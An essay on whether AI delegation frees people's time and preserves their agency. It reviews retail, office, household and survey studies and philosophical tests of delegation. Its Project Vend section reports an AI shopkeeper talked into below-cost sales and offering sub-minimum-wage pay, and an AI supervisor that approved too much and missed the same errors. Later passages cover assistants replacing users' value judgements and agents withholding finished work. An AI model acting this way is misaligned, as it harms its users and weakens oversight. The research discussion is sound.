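Checking is least worthwhile when mistakes do little harm and the orders are many and dull. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, let algorithms place orders of this kind at Tmall Mart, a shopping site with more than 500 million monthly users. *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, from the business school Chicago Booth, describes how three Alibaba researchers and Booth's Linwei Xin tested the algorithms against human buyers at Tmall Mart from August 2020 to November 2021. Buyers could not override the algorithms' decisions.

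One algorithm learned from data such as page views and social media trends. A more elaborate one also estimated how suppliers would react, for instance by delivering late and incompletely if Tmall placed an unusually large order during a lockdown. During the pandemic, human buyers ordered more but still ran out more often, because large orders took longer to arrive. The researchers estimated the gains from the two algorithms at $19 million and $31 million a year respectively on goods with sales of $10 million a day, or about 0.5 and 0.85 per cent of sales.

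The algorithms did best with goods that sell slowly, such as toilet brushes (Xin's example), rather than goods that sell every day, such as toilet paper. A single buyer had previously managed up to thousands of products, a process Xin calls tedious and prone to error. The number of products per buyer fell by 70 per cent, and by the end of the study the algorithms were restocking more than half of the products on the site. People still handled the best-selling goods, products with frequent promotions, and conversations with suppliers, who sometimes pass on information that no model has.

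A 70 per cent cut in products saves buyers less than 70 per cent of their hours, since a toilet brush needs less attention than toilet paper. The company gained that time rather than the buyers, who were meant to spend it on the goods that sell most. The case is still good evidence that AI can do some allocative work well without a human checking individual orders, though the conditions were favourable. The algorithms had one narrow job, Alibaba could measure the result in sales and stock, and customers came to little harm if they couldn't buy a toilet brush that day.

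### What it takes to supervise a shop

An agent that runs a whole shop needs much more watching. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has tried this in its own offices with the testing firm Andon Labs. In the first phase, reported in June 2025, a version of Claude named Claudius ran a small shop in the San Francisco lunchroom. It found suppliers competently but lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius if it were going into the vending business.

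Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business rarely had a loss-making week after that, and it opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic thought making the agent follow procedures was among the most useful changes. In terms of the calculation above, staff spent more time once, on instructions, and had fewer errors to fix afterwards.

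The need for supervision moved from everyday pricing to unusual requests. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote about what to name an AI agent, it also announced that an employee called Mihir had become chief executive of the business. A person could correct each of these mistakes in a minute, but only if they knew the law or noticed the error in time.

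Anthropic also tried having another AI agent, titled chief executive, supervise the first. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But the new agent approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which cost the business the whole sale. Anthropic suspected that the shop became profitable despite the new agent. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so the second caught few of the mistakes that mattered. An AI supervisor nearly eliminates the time people spend checking, but this helps only if it catches errors the first agent misses.

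People still approved every purchase, delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when awkward customers caused the agents trouble. Anthropic called this "a great deal of human support" but gave no figure for the hours, so whether the shop saved anyone time is unknown. The customers were also colleagues who enjoyed tricking the agent, which made the shop harder to run than an ordinary office shop. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably need less help, although an agent trading with the public would also meet people who wanted more from it than cheap goods.

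### Time saved in offices

The evidence for ordinary office work is better and includes a large randomised trial. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the email, document and meeting software they already used. Workers who used it in at least half of the weeks spent about 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 31 per cent. The average saving across everyone offered the tool, many of whom rarely opened it, was 1.3 hours a week.

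The time workers spent in meetings did not change. Dillon and colleagues attribute this to the need for cooperation. Workers can change how they handle email on their own, but they cannot shorten a meeting unless other people agree, and the typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with the tool. That is a serious limit for organising work, much of which consists of getting other people to agree.

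A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), studied more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms and found that those with the assistant answered as many email conversations as their colleagues, so they had not saved time by ignoring people. Total time in meetings rose significantly at as many firms as it fell. The paper suggests that some workers respond to better meetings by moving more of their work into them. That would be another rebound effect, though the data cannot show why meeting time changed.

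Three of the four economists behind the main trial worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Random assignment makes the email result hard to dismiss on those grounds, and the result comes from software logs rather than workers' impressions. But the logs do not record what anyone wrote or how good it was.

The savings look smaller when measured across whole jobs. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed Danish workers in eleven occupations that seemed especially open to AI, including accountants, teachers and office clerks. Chatbots saved an average of 3 per cent of working time, or a little over an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week.

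Denmark's official registers let the same economists check whether that hour showed up in pay or recorded working time. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) draws mainly on a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, linked to monthly records of pay and hours. It compares people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after the tools arrived. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, the average effect on both earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and reported large benefits.

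Recorded hours may miss some of the time AI saves, because an employee who finishes at four but stays until five is recorded as working until five. To get round this problem, Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, asked 5,512 workers in Korea how long they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time, and how AI had changed the time each task took. Those who had used AI in the previous week reported an average time saving of 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half had saved little or nothing, while a small group had saved more than a fifth of their time. Time spent on data analysis and problem-solving fell most, by 11.8 per cent. Handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that tended to take longer.

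The Danish and Korean figures are close, which is reassuring because the two surveys asked the question very differently. But both rely on workers' estimates of how much time they saved, and people are not very good at estimating this. The tools were also mostly chatbots and writing assistants, used between 2023 and mid-2025. An agent that completes a task could save far more time on each job than a tool that drafts an email, but these studies don't show how much of that time would be spent checking the agent's work.

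### Chores at home

The liberation argument seems most likely to hold in the home, because no employer can claim the time AI saves there. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024, and sorted websites into leisure and "productive" ones. According to Stanford University (2026), where one of the economists works, the productive group covers anything people do not do purely for enjoyment, such as job hunting, planning a trip or buying laundry detergent.

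Households that took up ChatGPT spent about as much time on online chores as before, and much more time on leisure sites. The leisure share of their browsing rose by about 30 percentage points. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made people between 76 and 176 per cent more efficient at these chores, far above the gains studies usually find at work. They suggest that people have more to gain at home because they are novices at most household tasks.

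The efficiency figure, however, comes from a model of how households divide their time online, not from timing chores, and the estimates that go into it are fragile. People may take up ChatGPT because their lives are changing, such as after losing a job, and they may have more free time anyway. To address this, the study predicts who would adopt ChatGPT from what each household had browsed in 2021, before its release, and uses only that predicted difference. But households one standard deviation higher on this browsing-based measure were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The method therefore in effect multiplies small differences in browsing by about forty, and it would multiply any unrelated trend among those households too.

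The estimated rise in leisure browsing, to about four and a half times its previous level, is so large that some such trend seems likely. The records also leave out phones and everything people do offline, so an extra hour of Netflix on a laptop may have replaced an hour of television. ChatGPT plausibly gave households some free time, but it is much less certain that it doubled their efficiency.

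Even a sound estimate of a household's gain would not show who in it gained, because the records cover a computer rather than each person using it. In the couples Daminger studied, one partner usually did most of the noticing and keeping track. A chatbot that compares hotels shortens the search, which couples often shared, but somebody still has to notice that half-term is three weeks away unless the chatbot has been set up to check the calendar. The gains also differed between households, since richer and younger ones took up ChatGPT faster and the gap was widening. A parent working two jobs would get the most out of an extra hour but may be among the last to have it.

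### Whether AI takes the drudgery

Saving people an hour of work is worth more to them if they disliked the work, and restocking toilet brushes and clearing an inbox both sound like drudgery. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that machines take the dullest work first and found some reason to doubt it.

Researchers asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks they knew well on 33 aspects of meaningful work, such as creativity, social connection and freedom in how to do the task. The language model GPT-4o then rated 10,131 tasks in the same way. The researchers called a task exposed if it fell in the top quarter of a patent-based index of what AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up. Exposed tasks scored higher than the others for creativity, happiness and freedom, but lower for emotional awareness, meeting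 people in person, building relationships and social connection.

The differences are small. The study counted any statistically reliable gap of at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale, though the gaps were larger in some sectors. Using the human ratings alone, the researchers reproduced every result except the one about creativity. The remaining results, on happiness and freedom, are arguably more worrying because they suggest that people may lose tasks in which they feel most in charge.

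Exposure is also different from use. A patent may describe a machine that nobody buys, and a worker may keep a task because they like it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of American workers which tasks they used AI for, and found that exposure scores explain only some of the pattern of use.

The finding is less alarming for organising and allocative work than the paper's title suggests. The exposed tasks that workers rated as creative and free cluster in fields such as the arts, engineering and science, where an art director might work out a basic layout. In office support, where much routine ordering and scheduling takes place, exposed tasks scored far lower on happiness, creativity and freedom, so clerks probably lose little enjoyment when they no longer have to reorder supplies such as printer paper.

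A better reason for concern is the kind of work that remains after delegation. The shop manager's 12 minutes of ordering included choosing what to buy, and perhaps a chat with the baker. The remaining 6 minutes are spent entirely on instructing, checking and repairing. That is a clear improvement for a manager who disliked ordering, but one who enjoyed it has lost the pleasant part and is left with a supervisor's job. The two hours saved each week may not fully make up for that. Suh and Oh found a similar mixture in Korea, where people who saved time tended to be more satisfied with their jobs, but relatively few were clearly better off when judged on both their time and the tasks they now did.

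### Who gets the time

The time that AI saves may become leisure for workers, extra output for employers, or unemployment when a firm needs fewer people. Only the leisure counts as full liberation from labour.

Suh and Oh think Korean workers mostly took the time AI saved them as leisure during the working day. If employers were getting the benefit, people who saved more time should have produced more, but the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, which is practically zero. The survey answers are noisy, since more than a third of users said their output had fallen. But the explanation is plausible, because an employee who finishes a report early has little reason to tell their employer.

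This kind of leisure is insecure. It lasts only until the employer notices, and the worker cannot easily use it to collect a child from school. Under the shorter working day of the 1920s, by contrast, workers had a recognised claim to their free hours and could leave the building.

In Denmark, employers seem to have received more of the time saved. Humlum and Vestergaard report that 85 per cent of chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks at work. AI had created some of these tasks, such as reviewing what a chatbot had written. About 17 per cent of users had taken on such new tasks in workplaces that promoted the tools, compared with 8 per cent where the employer did not. The Danish and Korean results may conflict less than they seem to, since someone can move on to another task and still do it at a gentler pace.

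Workers can also fill the time AI saves with more work, without anyone asking them to. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes a study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley. From April to December 2025, they followed an American technology company of about 200 people, observing work two days a week and conducting more than 40 long interviews. The company offered AI tools without requiring their use, but employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and let work run into more of the day. "You just work the same amount or even more", one engineer told the researchers. Employees sent prompts at lunch, or just before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away.

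Some of the extra work fell on colleagues. Product managers and designers began to write code with AI, and engineers then had to review it, correct it and coach the people who had produced it. In the net-time calculation, the designer saves the time the work would have taken by hand, but the engineer spends time checking and repairing it. A survey that asked only the designer would miss the engineer's time and record a large saving.

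Ye told Counts, of Berkeley's Haas business school, that people enjoyed the momentum while working with AI but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back. The study covered one company, in an industry where long hours are normal, and had no comparison group without AI. The result is consistent with research by Jiang and colleagues (2025), which Blank and colleagues mention, in which workers more exposed to AI at work put in longer hours.

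Some of the extra output may keep other people from being hired. Ranganathan and Ye noticed that employees were absorbing work that might once have justified hiring someone. If many firms did this, employment could fall behind without anyone losing a job. A report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US describes a similar pattern. As Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise it in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report found that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to firms not hiring people rather than to layoffs.

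How much of this is due to AI is uncertain, and the report also cites higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. April 2023 was only about five months after the release of ChatGPT, and few firms could have reorganised their staffing around it by then. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic.

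The figures for entry-level jobs are somewhat more suggestive. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Interest rates alone do not easily explain the difference, although technology firms use a lot of AI and are hurt more than most when borrowing is expensive.

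Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million to spend on training and other help for workers, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. RAISE US has a reason to expect displacement because it exists to help displaced workers, while its partners have reasons to play it down.

Other evidence suggests that AI is not the main cause. Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer young people working in exposed occupations in Denmark, but the fall was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. Their records end in December 2024, so they cannot rule out a later effect. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises a spring 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Among employers that had at least explored AI,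 46 per cent said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13 per cent said they had cut it. But these figures count employers, not jobs, and a few large firms that stop recruiting can outweigh many small ones that each hire one more person.

Whatever the cause, someone a firm never hires gains free time but no wage from that firm. They may not know that AI was involved, which makes it hard to protest or claim compensation. The economist Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues in an essay that Irwin and Brown quote that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments to people who lose their jobs. He would spend some of the gains from AI on new jobs in care, education and public services. When workers are scarce, he points out, they can demand better pay and conditions, and that could include a shorter week.

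## What human agency means, and when delegation reduces it

A shop manager who gets two hours a week back may or may not still be in charge of the shop, though the liberation argument requires that she is. Being in charge involves several things, and someone can lose one of them while keeping the rest.

### Four things a person can lose

Human agency is people's ability to shape what happens according to aims they hold and can revise. It depends on having a recognised right to make the choice, actual influence on the result, and the capacity to choose well. The sense of agency, meaning the feeling of being in control, often accompanies these but can also mislead. A shopkeeper who uses software to order bread could lose any one of the four:

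| What she loses | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The right to decide | She sells the shop to a chain. Head office now places the orders, though it always takes her advice. |
| Actual influence | The software accepts her changes, but the bakery sends whatever it baked too much of. |
| The capacity to decide well | She gets exactly what she orders, but after two years away from the counter she no longer knows what customers want. |
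| The sense of agency | The software follows her instructions so smoothly that she feels the shop runs without her. |

Feeling in control is a poor guide to the other three. Some landlords have fitted offices with thermostats that control nothing, because tenants complain less when they have a dial to turn. The formal right to decide can also mislead, as it did with the Frankish kings, and it means little when someone else holds all the information.

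### A test for delegation

One way to judge a particular case is to say that delegation preserves a person's agency over a task if three conditions hold:

1. The result would change if the person's aims changed.
2. The person could find out that the result had gone wrong.
3. The person could take the task back.

All three conditions must hold in practice, not just in the terms of service. The shopkeeper can check the first in a few minutes. If she tells the software that each wasted loaf bothers her as much as losing another 2, the order should fall from 113 loaves to 100. If it stays at 113, the software is not working from her aims, even if the number looks sensible.

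Finding out that something has gone wrong is often harder. Most people couldn't tell whether their pension fund was choosing bad investments, so they rely on auditors and regulators to notice. That seems good enough as long as the auditor answers to the savers and not to the fund. But the savers have then delegated the checking as well, so the same three conditions apply to the auditor.

People can take a task back without doing it by hand, for example by switching to another agent or hiring a person. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation does not by itself permanently disempower a society, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On a smaller scale, a family that can change its shopping agent in an afternoon is better placed to take the task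 back than one whose agent holds ten years of records that no competitor can read.

The test excludes the sense of agency because that feeling can differ from actual agency. A person can feel fully in control of a dial that does nothing, and may feel idle while an excellent agent works for them.

### The steward who always gets it right

Suppose a landowner's steward has, for ten years, ordered exactly what she would have ordered herself. She seems to have given up only a chore, but two very different stewards could have placed the same orders. One notices what she eats, asks when he is unsure, and would stop buying mutton the week she gave up meat. The other buys what he likes, which happens to match her tastes, so he would keep buying mutton after she gave up meat.

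Her agency is intact with the attentive steward, but with the other she has always got her way without having any influence over what arrived. Her lack of influence matters even though the unwanted mutton never came, because people's tastes change and she cannot tell from the receipts which steward she has.

The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further in *Republicanism* (1997), arguing that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the slave lives well only as long as the master chooses. The landowner is not in that position, since she can dismiss the steward, but she would be much closer to it if only he knew how the house ran.

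### The steward who knows better

The steward may buy better things than the owner would have bought. If she wants good wine but cannot tell it from bad, a steward who can will meet an aim she could not have met alone, which increases her influence over her own cellar. But she won't notice if he starts buying cheap wine and pocketing the difference, so she needs a friend who knows wine, or a second merchant, to check his purchases.

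"Better" can also mean better by the steward's standards. She likes butter, and he worries about her heart. If he quietly cuts out the butter, her aims no longer affect what she eats, even if he is right about her heart. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Who's in Charge?* that an AI assistant risks disempowering users when it replaces their value judgements with its own, even when this is meant to help them.

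The owner may thank the steward a year later for putting her on plain food, but that isn't strong evidence that he was right to do it. She may just have got used to it, and she might have got used to a very different diet under a steward with other ideas about food.

These two kinds of improvement can be very hard to tell apart from outside. An agent that cuts the shopkeeper's usual 121 loaves to 113 may have corrected her overestimate of demand or overruled her dislike of turning people away. To find out, it would have to ask whether she would rather run out of bread or throw some away. It is hard to justify an agent that never asks, since answering takes her perhaps half a minute.

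### The agent that remembers last year

An AI agent can learn a person's aims perfectly and still go wrong when those aims change. For this reason, Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, objects to making the main goal of AI design alignment, meaning the fitting of an agent to what its user wants. Schrage argues that an aligned agent fits a snapshot of the person's stated preferences, whereas human agency is the capacity to revise those preferences. In a summary of the paper, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy warns that an agent perfectly aligned with what someone wanted yesterday can quietly lock them into being the person they were then.

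This could happen in a household whose shopping agent learned last year that the family buys beef every week. This year the agent orders the beef, the family is busy and eats it, and the agent records another week of beef. By Christmas it has fifty more weeks of evidence, all from its own orders. The family was free to change its mind, but it no longer had to choose at the meat counter each week.

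In Schrage's own example, which covers a much shorter period, a chief financial officer clears a queue of seventeen recommendations from AI agents after midnight, before a call with investors, and goes to bed. Schrage draws on a 1978 article by the economist Thomas Schelling, who described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. The officer had different preferences when setting the quarter's priorities than when tired and wanting an empty queue, and an agent that obeys whoever is typing acts on the tired preferences. An agent can therefore give too much weight to preferences from last year or from the last minute.

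As a remedy, Schrage proposes that people write a charter for their agents, setting out what the agent may do alone, what it should question and when it must ask. In one of his examples, the officer has told an agent to flag any supplier renewal over 5 per cent, then at eleven at night tells it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and asks the officer to settle it, rather than obeying or refusing. For some important tasks, the agent would finish the work but hold it back until the person had revised the request, for example by changing an assumption or a constraint. This would irritate anyone whose first request was right.

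A charter also holds the officer deciding tonight to a rule made on an earlier day, which seems to be what Schrage objects to. He answers that the earlier rule has authority because the person made it deliberately and away from temptation, and remains free to change it just as deliberately. This answer works well when the officer is merely tired, but less well when the officer approves an expensive renewal at eleven at night because the supplier is a small firm that has just lost its biggest customer. The late decision may then express a concern that the daytime rule left out.

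Schrage would also measure how often people accept what their agents propose. An officer who changes one recommendation in seventeen defers about 94 per cent of the time. Schrage admits that the same rate could come from an expert with a well-tuned agent or from someone who has stopped paying attention.

He also raises an objection to his whole approach. People may not want to deliberate constantly about which of their selves should act, and this could crowd out the unselfconscious activity that makes up much of a good life. He writes that agents that simply do things "may be more mercy than menace". He therefore reserves his scheme for consequential decisions. That seems right, because if the officer spent three minutes reconsidering each of the seventeen recommendations, she would be up for another 51 minutes.

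Schrage's paper is theoretical and reports no trial of charters. He predicts that people who use agents to avoid deliberation will diverge from people who use them to deliberate better, and that the first group will truthfully report rising satisfaction and productivity. If he is right, satisfaction surveys would not detect the problem. For a family's groceries, prompts from the agent every few months to report any changes would probably be enough.

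### Giving up the shopping for politics

A woman hands all her shopping to an AI agent and spends the time campaigning to reopen the town library. She has perhaps given up a little control over her kitchen and gained some influence over her town, the same exchange Aristotle's gentleman made when he employed a steward. This is the most attractive version of the liberation argument. The three-part test applies to one task at a time, so it cannot show whether she has done well overall.

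She may not gain from this trade. She had nearly complete control over her dinner, but she is only one of thousands of people with a say over the library. The library does matter to far more people than her household's dinner. Any gain also depends on her spending the saved hours on the campaign, and many people would spend them on something else.

She takes a further risk if she starts to delegate the politics too. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who cares about a forest that a development would clear, but who has no time and asks an AI to draft a public comment. If the draft misstates their view and they send it anyway, they have acted against their own values, even though they understand the facts and could have written the comment themselves. A campaigner who lets software write all her letters to the council may gain free time without gaining any more say in what the council decides.

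### Choosing to delegate, and doing things oneself

Supporters of delegation can point out that choosing to delegate is itself an exercise of agency. A patient who asks a surgeon to operate has not lost control of her life, and neither has a diner who orders the set menu. Forbidding people to delegate their shopping would restrict them more than most shopping agents do.

Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They say that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. They also think that losing a skill does not always matter, since people who can no longer navigate by the stars are no less empowered if they have GPS. They are concerned with whether people come to believe false things, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

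Freely choosing to delegate does not guarantee freedom afterwards. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would give up his freedom to make any later choices. Delegating grocery shopping is nothing like slavery, but a milder version of his reasoning applies. People exercise agency more fully when they can undo the delegation and when they actually chose it. Many people have an AI agent only because it came with their phone or their employer installed it.

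Critics also reply that some activities have value only when people do them themselves. Mill imagined automatons that could build houses, try legal cases and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange human beings for them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experience they liked. He thought one reason to refuse was that people want to do certain things, not just feel as if they had done them.

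Some organising and allocating work is like this. An AI agent might choose a better birthday present than the friend who is paying for it, but the recipient partly values the thought the friend put into it. When siblings divide up a dead parent's belongings, software could find a split that everyone rates as fair, but they might still want to sit in the house and argue it out themselves. Delegating either task could meet all three conditions of the test, so the loss here is of something other than control. Sharma and colleagues found a related regret among people who had sent AI-drafted messages and later felt that "it wasn't me".

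Wheeler and colleagues call this the experiential value of human involvement, and their survey gives a rough idea of how much it affects people's preferences. They asked respondents how much of each task they would want an AI to do, on a five-point scale. Each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with an answer about 0.47 points higher, after adjusting for other factors, and each extra point of worry about losing fulfilment with an answer only about 0.08 points lower. These are correlations, and people may not foresee what they would miss. Still, the objection seems to apply strongly to a few tasks and hardly at all to most.

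### What people pay to keep a decision

Laboratory experiments can show whether people value control for its own sake, because researchers can set the exact amount of money at stake. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They had already estimated how likely each of them was to be right. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time if they had cared only about money. They did so 64.9 per cent of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

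In a typical choice, a participant might think she has a 60 per cent chance of answering her question correctly and her partner a 65 per cent chance of answering his. A correct answer pays $20, so a bet on herself is worth $12 on average and a bet on her partner is worth $13. If she bets on herself, she gives up an average of $1 to keep control. Overconfidence doesn't explain her choice, because the probabilities are her own estimates.

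The average premium for keeping control conceals differences between people. In a working-paper version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report that the most common premium was zero. More than a quarter of participants paid something to keep control, and some would pay to avoid having it. Most participants were students at one American university. The researchers suspect that they underestimated the premium, because the screen showed people their own probability estimates, which made the costly choice look foolish. In a version of the experiment without estimates, people bet on themselves more often.

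Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied a choice closer to delegation than betting on oneself is. They had participants either keep a decision or hand it to another person, and found the terms on which each participant was indifferent between the two. Each option then amounted to a gamble with known chances and payments. Later the same participants priced those gambles with no decision attached. If they cared only about money and risk, they should have valued the two gambles equally. Most valued the gamble from delegating more highly, so they had been demanding extra compensation for giving up the decision.

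Both experiments involved handing control to another person. Someone who dislikes being subject to another person's will might mind handing control to software less, or might mind it more if they remember the company behind it. Someone who likes carrying out their own decisions would mind handing control to a person or to software equally. The experiments also lasted only an hour or two, with a few dollars at stake and decisions that were new to the participants. People might feel differently about a decision they have made many times, and a parent who has planned dinner thousands of times might pay to hand over that task.

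A small amount of control may also be enough to satisfy people's preference for it. *Don't patronize me!*, an experiment on people's wish to make decisions themselves, cites research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) on algorithms that predict much better than people do. People were unwilling to use these algorithms unless they could slightly influence the predictions. A company that wanted users to accept its agent could therefore give them a slider that changes very little, which would protect their sense of agency much more than their actual influence.

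### What people say they would hand over

Surveys cover more realistic tasks, though respondents have no money at stake in their answers. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, 289 adults each judged nine tasks, giving 2,601 answers. Respondents wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0 per cent of answers, none of it in 16.0 per cent, and part of it in the rest. They chose complete automation most often for communication (25.3 per cent) and travel (21.1 per cent). For mental health and emotional support, they chose it in 10.0 per cent of answers and rejected any automation in nearly a third.

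People disagreed most sharply about personal finance, which had the third-highest share of answers in favour of complete automation and the second-highest share in favour of no automation. A bank that automated the same amount for every customer would therefore annoy many of them.

Wheeler and colleagues distinguish how much of a task the AI carries out from who has authority over it. They conclude that people often want to delegate the work but keep the authority. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. OpenAI's refund example divides work and authority in the same way.

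The evidence that most people want to keep the final decision is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The researchers coded 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do the task, and only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Nearly half asked the AI to do the task or take an action itself. Some people may have taken approval for granted, since nobody asked them about it directly, but the figure still gives the idea little support. The tasks were also hypothetical, so nobody had to approve forty requests a day.

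Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), and asked 52 AI experts about the same kinds of task. They used a five-level Human Agency Scale, on which the AI agent drives the task at the lowest two levels, the person and the agent are equal partners at the middle level, and the person drives the task at the top two. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary of the results, workers most often preferred an equal partnership. For nearly half of the 844 tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought technically necessary.

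Workers have a reason to say that a task needs a human, because their jobs may depend on it. Their answers are harder to interpret because the version of the scale that Ranjit and colleagues used asked how much of the worker's collaboration would be needed to complete the task effectively, which is a question about the task as much as about the worker's wishes. Wheeler and colleagues asked mostly about private life, where no wage is at risk, and still found complete delegation unpopular. Fear for jobs is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although the questions differed between the two surveys and their percentages are not comparable.

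What workers want also depends on what they think of the task. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), researchers asked workers how pointless their tasks felt. When a task felt one standard deviation more pointless, workers' desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. For such tasks, they wanted an agent that was fast, simple, decisive and rule-following. This fits the liberation argument well, but start-ups do not always build what workers want. The Stanford SALT Lab, which ran the survey of 1,500 workers, matched work tasks to companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and found that 41 per cent of the matches were in areas where workers had little desire for automation.

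All these surveys record what people would like. As *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out, studies of preferences don't show what happens once a firm has installed a system and workers have only the authority it leaves them. For example, a nurse may want an equal partnership with the rota software but not be given that choice.

### What happens to people who use AI every day

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours each in their homes and offices. Most felt more capable, and reported getting tasks done, thinking more clearly, managing their emotions and dealing better with other people.

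Participants reported fewer gains in what Beacock and colleagues call structural agency, the ability to navigate and shape institutions. One exception was Koh, a father in Singapore, who learned enough about autism to judge whether his son's clinicians knew their field. But participants generally did not feel that AI gave them more power over the labour market, government or technology itself. Elsa, a German actor and support worker, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. Valerie, who works in budgeting in Singapore, used the time AI saved her to take two-hour lunches with colleagues, which is a real benefit but not a gain in structural agency.

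Feeling capable also made people tolerant of failure. Rhonda, an American business owner, relied on a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt it had raised her from 60 per cent of her potential to over 80. She met two conditions of the test by noticing the failure and taking the task back, but she did not rely on the chatbot less afterwards. She may have been right if its other benefits were as large as she believed, but nobody measured them.

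The study's main limitation is that it records perceived agency, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or may not last. Several participants worried about losing their mental sharpness. The sample was small and consisted of daily users, so it left out anyone who had tried a chatbot, felt worse and stopped. Google paid for the research and employed several of the researchers. The participants mostly used chatbots, which gave them advice and drafts to act on, whereas an agent that places an order for them leaves users less to do and less to feel capable about.

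Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, and checked the classifier against human ratings. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions out of line with their values. Severe potential for each appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. It was most common for false beliefs, at 0.076 per cent, or about one conversation in 1,300.

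A conversation with great potential to disempower someone may not actually do so, just as most doctors don't disempower their patients even though they easily could. Signs that someone had actually acted against their values, such as later regret, appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues treat this as a probable minimum, because people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot.

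A rate per conversation can also understate how often a person meets a problem. If severe potential to distort beliefs were spread evenly, about a third of people who have ten conversations a week, or about 520 a year, would meet it at least once a year. It almost certainly isn't spread evenly. Rates were higher among vulnerable users and in conversations about personal life, so many people probably never meet it and a few meet it often. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

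In a separate set of chats with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and the AI supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Most of these users seem to have sent the messages with little or no change. The higher approval fits Schrage's prediction that people who stop deliberating will report being satisfied.

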